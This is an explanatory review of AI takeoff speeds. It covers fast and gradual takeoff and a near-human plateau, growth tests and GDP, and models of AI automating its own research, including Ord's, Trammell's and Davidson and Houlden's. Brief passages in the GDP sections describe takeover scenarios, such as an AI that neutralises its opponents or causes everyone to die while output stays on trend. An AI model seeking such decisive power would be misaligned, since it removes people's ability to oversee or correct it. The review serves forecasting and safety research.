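# Fast and gradual AI takeoff: what each implies for economic growth, work and biological risk

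## What do fast takeoff, gradual takeoff and a near-human plateau mean?

AI takeoff is the transition from artificial intelligence (AI) that does mental work about as well as people to AI that does it far better. It has not happened, and forecasters disagree about whether it would take days, years or decades. Some expect AI to stop near human level and stay there. These differences matter because a country with twenty years to adapt can retrain people, rewrite its tax code and build vaccine factories, but one with six months can do very little of that.

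### Human-level AI and superintelligence

*Human-level AI* is AI that can do most cognitive work about as well as a skilled person. It is more often called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a term with no settled meaning. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists eight definitions. Language models largely drafted this review, under human direction, for the research organisation RAND. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Some surveys of researchers use a less demanding definition, a machine that can carry out most professions as well as a typical person.

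Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI risk, writes in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that people can agree on a phrase like "virtually all cognitive tasks" while picturing very different machines. She would rather forecast a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems with enough chips, power plants and robots to keep copying themselves if every human died. AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* goes further, arguing that we could only tell in hindsight that a system had been AGI, because people care about AGI for its effects and those depend on where the system operates. This is a fair objection to naming a single date, but it matters less for comparing paths, which requires only a rough start and finish.

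Takeoff ends at *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every cognitive field. Definitions of this endpoint vary too. Toner, in *The term AGI is almost useless*, defines it as AI far smarter than humans "in most or all ways", while AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* requires AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. How a forecaster defines the start and end of takeoff affects how long it seems to take. Cotra suspects that many people who expect AGI within a year or two have a mild version in mind, which makes the takeoff they foresee look longer than it would under a stricter definition of AGI.

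### When, how long, how smoothly, and how visibly

People confuse four questions about takeoff: when it starts, how long it lasts, whether progress is smooth throughout, and how soon its effects appear in the economy. Almost any combination of answers is possible.

Forecasters call a takeoff's starting date a *timeline*. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2026) treats timelines and takeoff speeds as separate forecasts. This makes sense because a takeoff could start decades from now and finish in a month, or start next year and take thirty years.

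Progress can be very fast without being discontinuous. A *discontinuity* is a jump well above what the earlier trend predicted, and AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures its size by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same gain. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares fast, continuous progress to Mount Everest, where no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away, but the mountain is still steep. In Tom Davidson's model of takeoff, AI improves continuously as developers use more computing power and find better algorithms. Even assuming no sudden kink, Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, gave a takeoff of under a year a probability of about 15%.

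This is harder to see because many writers say "slow takeoff" when they mean a smooth one. *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster*, an essay by the blogger Raemon, points out that a smooth takeoff may well finish at an earlier date than an abrupt one, since AI that is useful early also speeds up AI research early. A commenter on the essay describes a takeoff that is late, short and smooth. Suppose today's methods need only more scale to reach superintelligence, but training a superintelligence takes about 10³⁴ arithmetic operations and training the first AI that transforms the world takes about a third as many. Decades might pass before anyone could afford either, but tripling the computation to get from the first to the second might then take only a year.

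Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when products put it to wide use and when productivity or employment figures change. In American manufacturing, the gains from electricity came two to four decades after its first adoption. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months), but signing up for a chatbot is a much smaller change than rebuilding a factory around it. Davidson similarly distinguishes *capabilities takeoff* from *impact takeoff*. In 2023 he guessed that AI would take about three years to go from being able to readily do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. He guessed that the share of tasks AI actually does would take around ten years to rise from 20% to more than 95%, provided people kept AI under control.

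### Good, Bostrom and Christiano on speed

The idea of a takeoff goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an *intelligence explosion*. He gave no timetable for it, and each round could take a day or a decade, depending on how hard the next improvement is to find.

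In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, classified takeoffs by how long AI capability takes to rise from human level to superintelligence. In AI Impacts' summary of his scale, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test of takeoff speed that doesn't depend on agreeing what intelligence is. He defined takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a four-year interval that ends before the start of the first one-year interval in which it doubles. If the two intervals could overlap, every takeoff would count as slow, because a growing economy that doubles in one year has also at least doubled over the four years ending at the same moment.

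Christiano's "slow" takeoff is still extremely fast. If output grows by a fraction *g* each year, it doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. At 2.5% a year, an ordinary rate for the world economy, doubling takes 28 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, more than seven times the ordinary rate, and doubling in one year requires 100%. An economy that kept up the "slow" pace of one doubling every four years would grow to 128 times its original size in 28 years, though Christiano expected the whole process to last only a few years. His slow takeoff is moderate on Bostrom's scale, so the meaning of "slow" in this literature depends on the author.

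AI Impacts checked how often world output has failed this test by looking for times when it doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, another between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Going by this record, another failure would be very unusual, although estimates of Stone Age output are unreliable.

A small model in the comments on *A slow takeoff might still look fast* makes the outcome look much less settled. In the model, total output is human output plus AI output, AI is a perfect substitute for human work, and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from matching human output to three times as much (the total goes from 2 to 4). Over the previous four years, AI output grew from almost nothing to parity, which nearly doubled the total, and ordinary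 growth supplies the rest, so the takeoff just counts as slow. If AI output instead grows tenfold every year, the one-year doubling begins when AI produces only an eighth as much as people do, and AI's contribution over the previous four years has raised the total by about 12%. That takeoff counts as fast, though AI output grows at a constant rate in both cases. In the same comments, Christiano raised his probability of a fast takeoff by this test from 30% to between 40% and 50%, with nearly all of the increase in worlds close to the boundary.

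Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued for a fast takeoff, holds a view far from the boundary. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a record of a written debate between the two, he mainly expects that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 ...". World output would stay on trend until an AI arrived that was clever enough to ignore the economy, so there would never be a measurable boom.

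### Is GDP the right thing to watch?

People who don't share Yudkowsky's forecast can still doubt that gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of an economy's output, is a good measure of takeoff. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argues that GDP may move too late to warn of the *point of no return*, when people lose most of their power to reduce the risk from AI. Advances in AI would lead to both the point of no return and faster growth, but after separate delays, so the point of no return could come first.

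As a precedent, he notes that by 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and others could do little to reverse this, yet world output began to grow quickly only around 1850. He also sketches two futures in which Christiano's test gives the wrong result. In one, inventions take years to spread, so growth leaps from 3% a year to 300% without stopping at 30%, although everybody had watched AI improve and worried about it for years. In the other, a government builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. That is too expensive to transform the economy, but the system is clever enough to neutralise its opponents. Output climbs only after this decisive event, at a pace the test would class as slow.

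The historical case is weaker than the two sketches. A commenter on the essay rescaled that case to modern growth rates. In this version, American output doubles in 15 years, about as fast as it ever has, then doubles again in seven, and an observer accepts that growth has changed only at the end of the second doubling. The observer is late, but the statistics would already have shown a record-breaking boom. Christiano also disputes the delays. He replied that developers can ship AI products far more quickly than earlier inventions, so a given generation of AI could speed up the economy in the months or years before a much better one appears.

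GDP also has the advantage of already being measured. Kokotajlo's preferred signs of a slow takeoff include early accidents that serve as warnings, public awareness of the risk and a wide spread of power among AI developers, but he concedes that they have no precise criteria. Two people who bet on them could argue for years about who had won. For questions about living standards and wages, GDP is close to what matters, so there is little reason to give it up. But it is a poor warning sign for dangers that don't require AI to be deployed across the economy, such as an engineered epidemic.

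### Three paths

Most of the disagreement is about which of three paths AI will follow. A *fast takeoff* lasts months or less, or at most a year or two, and leaves society little time to adjust. A *gradual takeoff* spreads over many years, and each stage comes into wide use before the next arrives. On a *near-human plateau*, AI reaches about human level and stays there for decades. A takeoff of three or four years falls between the first two, and is best classified by whether people have time to put one generation of AI to work before the next arrives.

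In a Planned Obsolescence essay from early 2026, Cotra supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who develop batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. She then asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would make in each calendar year. People who believe in a fast takeoff expect AI to improve its own software to a vastly superhuman level within months, while physical technology barely changes, and then to produce centuries' worth of inventions in months, weeks or even days. In the "slow" version, the acceleration depends on AI and robots also taking over the production of chips and machines, so physical signs appear earlier and progress speeds up more gradually. Cotra's slow version still makes the world unrecognisable within years, which is much faster than a gradual takeoff has to be.

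She suspects that many people who worry little about AI expect no takeoff at all. In their view, automated science might speed up research modestly, or might only keep it at its present pace when it would otherwise have stagnated. Sarma and colleagues describe a related "persistent bottleneck" position, in which limits on hardware, data or theoretical insight could delay superintelligence by a decade or more after AI fully automates research. A near-human plateau takes this further, with AI never surpassing a competent professional. Such AI would still be an unusual addition to an economy, because anyone could copy it and run it around the clock.

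### Two terms from economics

How much such a machine would add depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, a measure of how easily one input or task can replace another. Imagine an economy with two equally important tasks, where AI multiplies the output of one by 100 and the other stays the same. If the tasks are perfect substitutes, total output rises about fiftyfold, because people can use more of the first in place of the second. At an elasticity of one, it rises tenfold. At one half, it does not quite double, and further progress on the first task can never take it past double, because the second task limits total output. Much of the disagreement about growth is about this number. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, found that standard growth models typically predict explosive growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising, once capital such as computers and robots can replace labour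 very effectively. In the comments on *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, Christiano expects human and AI work to continue to depend on each other enough to slow a takeoff noticeably, while another commenter thinks the effect is small enough to ignore.

*Diminishing returns to research* means that each further improvement takes more research effort than the last. If the first doubling of a program's efficiency takes a team one year, and every later doubling takes twice as much work as the one before, the same team will need two years for the second doubling, four for the third and eight for the fourth. To keep up one doubling a year, the team would have to double in size every year. Human staff have never grown that fast for long, but AI researchers are software, and each improvement could increase their number or their skill. Takeoff speed depends largely on whether research effort grows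 faster than the problems get harder.

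## How could AI that does AI research speed itself up?

AI systems that can do AI research could speed up that research through a *software feedback loop*. Suppose a company's AI systems write its training code, choose its experiments and interpret the results, and they find an algorithm that does the same work with half the computation. The company can then run twice as many AI researchers on the chips it already has, or use the freed computation to train a more capable one. More or better researchers find the next improvement sooner, and the company uses that improvement to repeat the process.

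AI could also design better chips, but someone then has to make them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) focuses on software because a company can use an improved program almost immediately, while new hardware usually takes years to build.

Chan and colleagues also estimate how many AI researchers one company could run. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, or one working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million AI researchers. The estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way, and it assumes that an expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models, which could be optimistic. But even two million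 is far more than the few thousand people who do this work at the leading companies. Much of the speed-up might therefore come when AI first takes over the research, before that research has produced a better AI.

### The standard equation

The usual model of the loop comes from the economics of innovation. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for how fast technology improves:

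dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

In the AI version, *A* is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research a given amount of computation can do, and dA/dt is the rate at which it rises. *L* is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) sets how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way, which economists call "stepping on toes". Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only about 41% if λ is 0.5. β (beta) allows for diminishing returns, or "fishing out", and a larger β means that good ideas become hard to find more quickly. At β = 1, a fixed team adds the same amount to *A* every year, which is an ever smaller percentage of the total.

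With a fixed team, any β above zero makes percentage growth decline. Jones's explanation for why technology has kept growing anyway is that the population kept growing too. With AI researchers the number depends on *A* itself. If a company devotes an amount of computing power *C* to running them, the labour they supply is L = C × A. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, substitutes this into Jones's equation and gets

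dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Better software now enlarges the workforce, which adds λ to the exponent of *A*, and uses up the easy ideas, which subtracts β. The whole exponent is *r* = 1 + λ − β. If the company buys no more chips, *C* stays fixed and *r* determines how *A* grows. If *r* is above 1, every improvement raises the growth rate. If *r* is exactly 1, *A* grows by the same percentage each year. If *r* is below 1, *A* keeps rising, but by a smaller percentage each year.

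The letter *r* also stands for the ratio λ/β in papers from Forethought, a research organisation that has done much of the recent modelling of the loop. The threshold is still 1, because λ/β exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, but the ratio and the exponent differ away from that threshold. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) also multiply λ by a fraction, α (alpha), to represent labour's role in research, as opposed to that of computing power for experiments. Their central values (α = 0.5, λ = 0.6, β = 0.25) give a ratio of 1.2 but an exponent of only 1.05, barely above the value for steady growth.

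### A thousandfold gain

Suppose software has to become about a thousand times more efficient, which takes ten doublings, and the first doubling takes six months. In the equation, each later doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before, which is 81% as long at r = 1.3 and 123% as long at r = 0.7.

| Exponent *r* | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
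| 1.3 | 6 months | 2.6 months | 4 weeks | 28 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 6 months | 14 months | 39 months | 15 years |

The top and bottom rows differ little at first. The second doubling finishes after about 11 months at r = 1.3 and after 13 months at r = 0.7, a gap that noisy measurements could easily hide. In the same example, mistaking Davidson and Houlden's ratio of 1.2 for their exponent of 1.05 would shorten the estimate for all ten doublings from 52 months to 35.

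Davidson and Houlden turn the equation into a forecast by adding a starting jump and a ceiling on software efficiency. The jump comes from AI that can replace every human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They guess that this would make software progress between 2 and 32 times faster, with a median of 8. They include a ceiling because no software could make a pocket calculator think like a top expert, and they put it between a million and 10¹⁶ times the starting efficiency. In their model, the ratio *r* falls by a fixed amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling, so progress that accelerates at first later slows down and stops.

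Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with different guesses. In about 60% of the runs, the loop packed more than three years of AI progress into one year, and in about 20% it packed in more than ten. A "year of progress" here means a year at the recent pace, counting gains from both chips and software, and they credit software with half of those gains. The 60% figure therefore depends less on the loop than it seems to. If software progress became eight times faster and then never accelerated again, a year would still contain four years of AI progress. The three-year result depends most on the guess about the starting jump, which draws heavily on researchers' opinions. The ten-year result depends more on the feedback, because it requires the ceiling to be very far away and returns to research to stay favourable until software gets close to it. Davidson and Houlden describe the exercise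 as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers.

### How short can each round get?

At r = 1.3, the doublings in the thousandfold example shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into 32 months. Efficiency would then become infinite four months after the thousandfold mark, which is impossible. Mathematicians call the point where this happens a singularity. On a graph, the curve climbs ever more steeply towards a vertical line, its asymptote, without crossing it. Hardly anyone who uses the equation expects this to happen. They think the equation could fit the facts for a while and then stop fitting, but they disagree about how soon.

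Ord, who works on AI governance at Oxford, thinks singular growth is harder to achieve than the economists' models imply, because the models leave out *generation time*, the time one cycle of AI improvement takes. In the models, each tiny improvement starts to help at once, but a real company first has to train a system, test it and put it to work.

Delays in feedback make a large difference. For example, an *A* that starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A² a year, so that *r* is 2, becomes infinite after exactly one year if feedback is instant. If the gains feed back only once a year, *A* goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This is faster than any exponential growth, but *A* is finite at every date, and would be even if each year's gain were far bigger.

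Ord proves that a model with separate rounds can reach a singularity only if the rounds shorten so fast that infinitely many of them take a finite time, and *A* grows without limit over those rounds. If the rounds last a year, then half a year, a third, a quarter and so on, their total length is infinite, so there is no singularity however much *A* grows each round. If they last a year, a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, they add up to two years, and adding just 1 to *A* each round is enough for it to reach infinity. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985, in which AI takes over the work of making computers faster and each doubling of their speed halves the wait for the next. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one and the third six months, and computer speed reaches infinity after four years.

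Even with instant feedback, growth can be faster than exponential and have no asymptote. This happens if *A* grows at a rate of *A* log(*A*) instead of a power of *A*, perhaps because each AI researcher becomes slightly more productive as the others multiply. Only a narrow range of equations behaves this way when feedback is instant, but with a minimum generation time, no faster-than-exponential growth has an asymptote.

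How far AI could shorten the rounds depends on what it is improving. In Ord's examples, a round takes decades for a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips, and months for pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. AI can redesign a model's scaffolding, the surrounding software that gives it tools and instructions, in seconds. But an AI that kept rewriting its own scaffolding would soon run out of useful changes, because the model inside would stay the same. Chan and colleagues point out that large training runs can take three months or more. In the example at r = 1.3, doublings take less than three months by the fifth one.

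To reduce delays from training, companies can keep improving a model after its main training instead of starting again, or use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. Davidson and Houlden modelled the second option by assuming that training time halves whenever the pace of software progress doubles, and that each halving requires one extra doubling of software efficiency. Their main probability estimates hardly change. But they set no minimum length for a training run, and Ord argues that there probably is one.

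If generation time reaches a minimum and each round multiplies *A* by the same factor, Ord expects growth in *A* to accelerate only while AI is taking over the research and shortening the rounds. *A* would then grow by a steady percentage, far above the rate human researchers achieve, and eventually level off as software approached its limits.

Ord's proof doesn't rule out a fast takeoff, because it is about reaching infinity and a takeoff only has to reach superintelligence. He says that if AI made research a steady ten times faster, with no acceleration after that, each year would still contain a decade of progress. His result matters more for how forecasters read the data. Suppose some measure of AI grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. In the standard equation, a rising growth rate always means a singularity is ahead, but Ord shows that these figures also fit a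 curve without one. He suggests that governments could require the leading companies to report their generation times, which would give forecasters information that growth rates alone don't provide.

### Can millions of AI researchers work at once?

Trammell (2026) criticises a different part of the equation, the term L^λ, in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. With λ below 1, each doubling of the workforce less than doubles the pace of research, but it raises the pace by the same proportion however large the workforce already is. If λ is 0.5, a workforce a hundred times as large does research ten times as fast, and one a trillion times as large does it a million times as fast, which would fit a decade of research into about five minutes.

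Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, finds this implausible. He imagines engineers trying to make a robot factory produce robots more cheaply. No matter how many of today's engineers work on it, the factory's productivity won't double in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times.

AI research has the same difficulty. Some calculations in training runs and experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. With more chips, a company can run more experiments at once, but no single experiment finishes sooner. Nor can it try every possible model at once, because a model with 10 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) has at least 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible versions. Researchers also have to avoid duplicating each other's work, since a second team that discovers the same algorithm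 adds no new discovery, whereas a second robot factory doubles the number of robots produced.

Trammell therefore adds *parallelization technology* to the model, meaning the tools and methods that let many researchers divide up a problem and combine their results. Software from Anthropic that coordinates teams of AI agents is an example. Effective research effort is then either the research effort available or the amount that this technology makes usable, whichever is smaller.

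The effect of automating research now depends partly on how fast parallelization technology improves. If it keeps up with the growing workforce, the standard result holds. If it falls behind the workforce but still improves faster than the technology the researchers are working on, progress still explodes, but more slowly. If it improves just fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

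History gives little guidance here. Trammell thinks past research was usually held back by a shortage of researchers before a shortage of ways to use them, so old data would not show the limit. Chan and colleagues similarly point out that economists have tested these equations against growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates the loop could produce.

AIs that do research should be easier to organise than people. A new copy can start with everything its colleagues know, without years of education. Trammell thinks this could bring a large one-time gain, though such a gain only moves the limit. Research could also speed up without a bigger workforce. AI could develop better judgement about which experiments to run, or companies could build copies that think differently. Today's copies are very alike, and Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics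 more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Nobody knows how many AI agents can work on a problem before adding more stops helping. Trammell proposes testing this by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same deadline and the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train. Without such experiments, his argument can't show that the loop would stall at any particular point. But the argument doesn't require an unlimited number of agents. If one company could run 20 million AI researchers, it would be far outside the range of past experience from the first day.

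### Does research also need more chips for experiments?

A larger workforce also needs computing power to test its ideas, and better software doesn't supply more chips. The loop can continue if researchers can make up for this with cleverly designed experiments. Otherwise, extra researchers will mostly wait for computing time. Parker Whitfill of MIT and Cheryl Wu of Yale treat this as a question about the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power, which measures how easily one can replace the other.

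Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when the loop accelerates if the stock of chips stays fixed. With an elasticity above 1, it accelerates if λ exceeds β, as in the standard equation. At exactly 1, labour's contribution shrinks to a fraction of λ, which is the version Davidson and Houlden use. Below 1, the fixed stock of chips limits research effort, however many researchers there are. Progress could then accelerate only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. In that case, a fixed team of humans could set off an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

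Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When computing becomes cheap relative to researchers' wages, a company that can easily replace one with the other will buy a lot more computing for each researcher. This gave an elasticity of 2.58, well above 1. But useful experiments may have to grow with a company's largest models, so Whitfill and Wu also made an estimate that replaced raw computing power with the number of experiments of nearly that size a company could run. The elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

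The two calculations use the same companies and prices but disagree because they measure computing in different units. One uses the amount of computation, which became much cheaper compared with wages over the decade, while computing took up a growing share of research spending. Companies that spend a larger share on something as it gets cheaper are probably using it to replace something else. The other uses the number of experiments that could be run at the scale of the largest models. Those models grew faster than computation became cheaper, so the price of one such experiment rose, and by more than wages did. By this measure, companies spent a growing share on something that was becoming more expensive, as people do with things they can't do without.

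Whether to measure research capacity by raw computing power or by the number of experiments depends on how much a small experiment can reveal about a large model. If useful experiments can stay the same size while the largest models grow, raw computing power is the right measure, and the loop has plenty of room to speed up. If experiments have to grow in step with those models, the number of experiments is the right measure, even if each one needs only a thousandth of the computing power of a full training run. Chan and colleagues note that researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small models in some cases and that AI might find better ways to do it, but that small experiments may reveal little about methods for ever larger systems. More efficient algorithms alone don't let a company run more experiments relative to its largest training runs, because they make both more efficient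 in the same proportion.

The data are too weak to choose between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and no direct figures for how much computing went to research. They took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. The number of full-size experiments therefore never changes in their data, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. When they calculated computing prices differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is too close to 1 to show which side of the threshold it falls on. Until AI companies publish better records, bottlenecks in computing power remain a serious but unproven objection to a takeoff driven by software alone.

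### More researchers or better ones?

In the equation L = C × A, a thousandfold rise in *A* produces a thousand times as many researchers of the same ability. Ord therefore says the equation describes a "labour explosion", not an intelligence explosion. Modellers have a practical reason to count copies, since there is no agreed way to measure intelligence. However, a takeoff ends at superintelligence, which is not the same as a very large number of human-level researchers.

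For this reason the equation may understate how fast the loop could run. A company can have its AI researchers make their successors smarter rather than cheaper, if that pays better. Chan and colleagues add that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius. If so, greater ability would speed up research by more than a count of researchers would indicate.

Davidson and Houlden try to account for ability by converting it into an equivalent number of copies. If a more capable system speeds up research as much as doubling the number of copies would, they count it as one doubling of software. Based on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity, they guess that doubling training efficiency, and using the gain to train a more capable model, speeds up research about as much as doubling the number of copies twice. They admit that such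 conversions are speculative. If there are discoveries that no number of ordinary researchers could make, no conversion rate would be correct.

Tasks that AI can't do can also limit how much a growing AI workforce speeds up research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, distinguishes *capability*, the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform, from *efficiency*, the amount of research it does on those tasks with each unit of computation. Gains in efficiency are like adding more AI researchers, but without gains in capability, the tasks that still need people eventually limit the pace of research. Suppose that these tasks take up a tenth of the time in a research project and that nobody can do them faster or alongside the rest. If AI did the other nine tenths instantly, the project would still take a tenth as long as before, and doubling the number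 of AI researchers wouldn't shorten it further. Finishing any sooner would require AI that can do some of the remaining tasks.

The choice of AI measure also matters to forecasters. A popular one from the evaluation organisation METR is the *time horizon*, which is roughly how long a task can take a human and still be completed by an AI system in about half of its attempts. Ord points out that this could go to infinity without anything strange happening, because it would only mean that the system could handle the kinds of tasks METR tests, however long they were. The system might still learn slowly from new experience or lack originality, which the tests don't cover.

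Much recent progress has come from training AI on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Ord thinks performance on problems without such a check might stop improving, even with unlimited computing power. AI that improves its own software could then reach the limits of software efficiency and still be no better than people at some kinds of intellectual work.

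## Could capability jump for other reasons, or is progress usually gradual?

The software feedback loop could produce a fast takeoff without a sudden jump in capability, but other arguments for a fast takeoff depend on one. A jump could happen if AI gained one skill it had been missing, if a capable model arrived when companies already owned enough chips to run millions of copies, or if someone invented a much better training method. Gradual progress could also look like a jump to outsiders if companies kept their best models to themselves and then released them.

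### Missing skills, spare chips and new methods

Many jobs need several skills at once, so an AI that lacks one of them can be almost useless for the job. Suppose an AI writes code, reads contracts and searches the web as well as a professional, but loses track of its plan after an hour, so it can't finish a week-long project. If its developer fixes its memory, the AI can use its other skills together and goes from finishing almost no such projects to finishing most of them. Astral Codex Ten describes an extreme version, in which a single insight turns "mere brute-force pattern matchers" into "true intelligence".

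Gaining a missing skill would cause a large jump only if the skill matters in most kinds of work, arrives suddenly, and is one people can't supply themselves. If a manager could remind a forgetful AI of its plan every hour, companies would get much of the benefit before its memory was fixed. And if its memory improved from an hour to a day and then to a week, it would take on longer projects gradually.

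A large stock of chips would multiply the effect of a newly capable model. Forecasters call this a *hardware overhang*. Chan and colleagues' 20 million AI researchers at OpenAI would be an example. But if the first model good enough for the job cost a thousand times as much to run as they assume, the same chips would run only 20,000 copies at first, and the number would grow as costs fell. An overhang can't cause a jump by itself, because if the previous model was nearly as good, the company could already have been running millions of copies of it.

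New training methods have produced at least one clear break. In ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles from 2019, the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), making language models larger did little to raise scores, and the best entry in a 2024 competition scored 53.5% by training further on the puzzles during the test. Language models began to do well when OpenAI's o1 and o3 models introduced reasoning at length before answering. Even in March 2026, the newest models did poorly without it. However, the practical benefits of reasoning models, such as better coding tools, arrived over about a year.

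A smaller break came in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic combined hundreds of benchmarks into one score and found that its models had recently improved between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on the date it used to divide the two periods. It attributed the gains it could identify to human research, not to help from AI. Few of the benchmarks were hard enough to measure the new model well, so its score is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in computer security, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, based mostly on how well models write code that exploits software flaws.

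An advance like this could be a single boost, after which progress returns to its old pace, or it could be the start of a faster trend. Only a faster trend would shorten a takeoff by much. *Over eight months of progress in two* raises the possibility that Mythos Preview is the start of one.

### Apes, reactors and slightly worse versions

Yudkowsky's main precedent for a jump is the difference between apes and people. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's design but far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the world. Natural selection favoured human ancestors who were good at chipping stone tools and outwitting each other, and the brains that resulted also enabled people to build nuclear reactors. He concludes that a small change in design can bring a huge range of abilities at once, and that AI developers could stumble on such a change.

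He also expects thresholds like the one in a nuclear chain reaction, where neutrons from one round of splitting atoms set off the next. Over 10,000 rounds, the reaction shrinks to less than a ten-thousandth of its original size if each round is 0.999 times the size of the one before, and grows about 22,000-fold if each is 1.001 times the size. An AI's ability to improve itself might have a similar threshold, with almost no warning before the AI crosses it.

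In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself. Someone would therefore build a slightly worse AGI first, and that would already transform the world. He doesn't think the jump from apes to humans is a good precedent, because evolution selected for reproduction, not engineering, and abilities that nobody is aiming at can change abruptly. AI companies aim directly at usefulness. If a simple change would make AI far more useful, they should find it early, while their systems are still weak, so its first effects would be modest. The discussion of *Continuing the takeoffs debate* centers on whether developers would find such changes early or could miss them, as evolution did.

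The same disagreement came up over AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players. Yudkowsky thinks it broke the trend with only a small amount of new technology. Christiano guessed, without checking in detail, that the gains would look regular after accounting for how much more DeepMind spent than earlier programmers. If he is right, large jumps are most likely in fields that few people have invested in, and AI research is no longer one of those.

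Robin Hanson, an economist who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, bases his case for gradual progress on competition. He expects AI to advance through many small improvements by many teams, which copy and buy from one another, so no team gets far ahead. He also expected different fields to need a lot of specialised knowledge. Yudkowsky thinks GPT-3, a 2020 language model that could do many kinds of task, refuted Hanson. GPT-3 is evidence against the need for specialised systems, but it provides little evidence about competition.

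Christiano's argument requires a partly capable AI to be partly useful. That might not hold if AI is like uranium, where half the critical mass doesn't produce half a nuclear explosion, or if regulators keep weaker systems out of use. Hanson's argument requires good ideas to spread before their inventors can use them to gain a large lead, which is less likely if companies keep their training methods secret. Yudkowsky's argument requires an important threshold, with either little profitable AI just below it or too little time to put that AI to use.

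So far, events have fitted Christiano's view better. In 2021 he predicted that coding assistants would start out poor and improve gradually, greatly speeding up programming before anything more dramatic happened. Coding tools have developed roughly that way. But Yudkowsky's threshold could still be ahead, and he would also expect useful products before it.

### How often has technology jumped?

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, looked for jumps in the history of technology. Its researchers used their own knowledge, web searches and suggestions to list inventions that might have caused one, then found historical data on what each invention improved. They measured jumps in years ahead of the previous trend. For example, if a record of 600 has been rising by two a year and reaches 800 five years later, it has made 100 years of progress in five,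 which puts it 95 years ahead.

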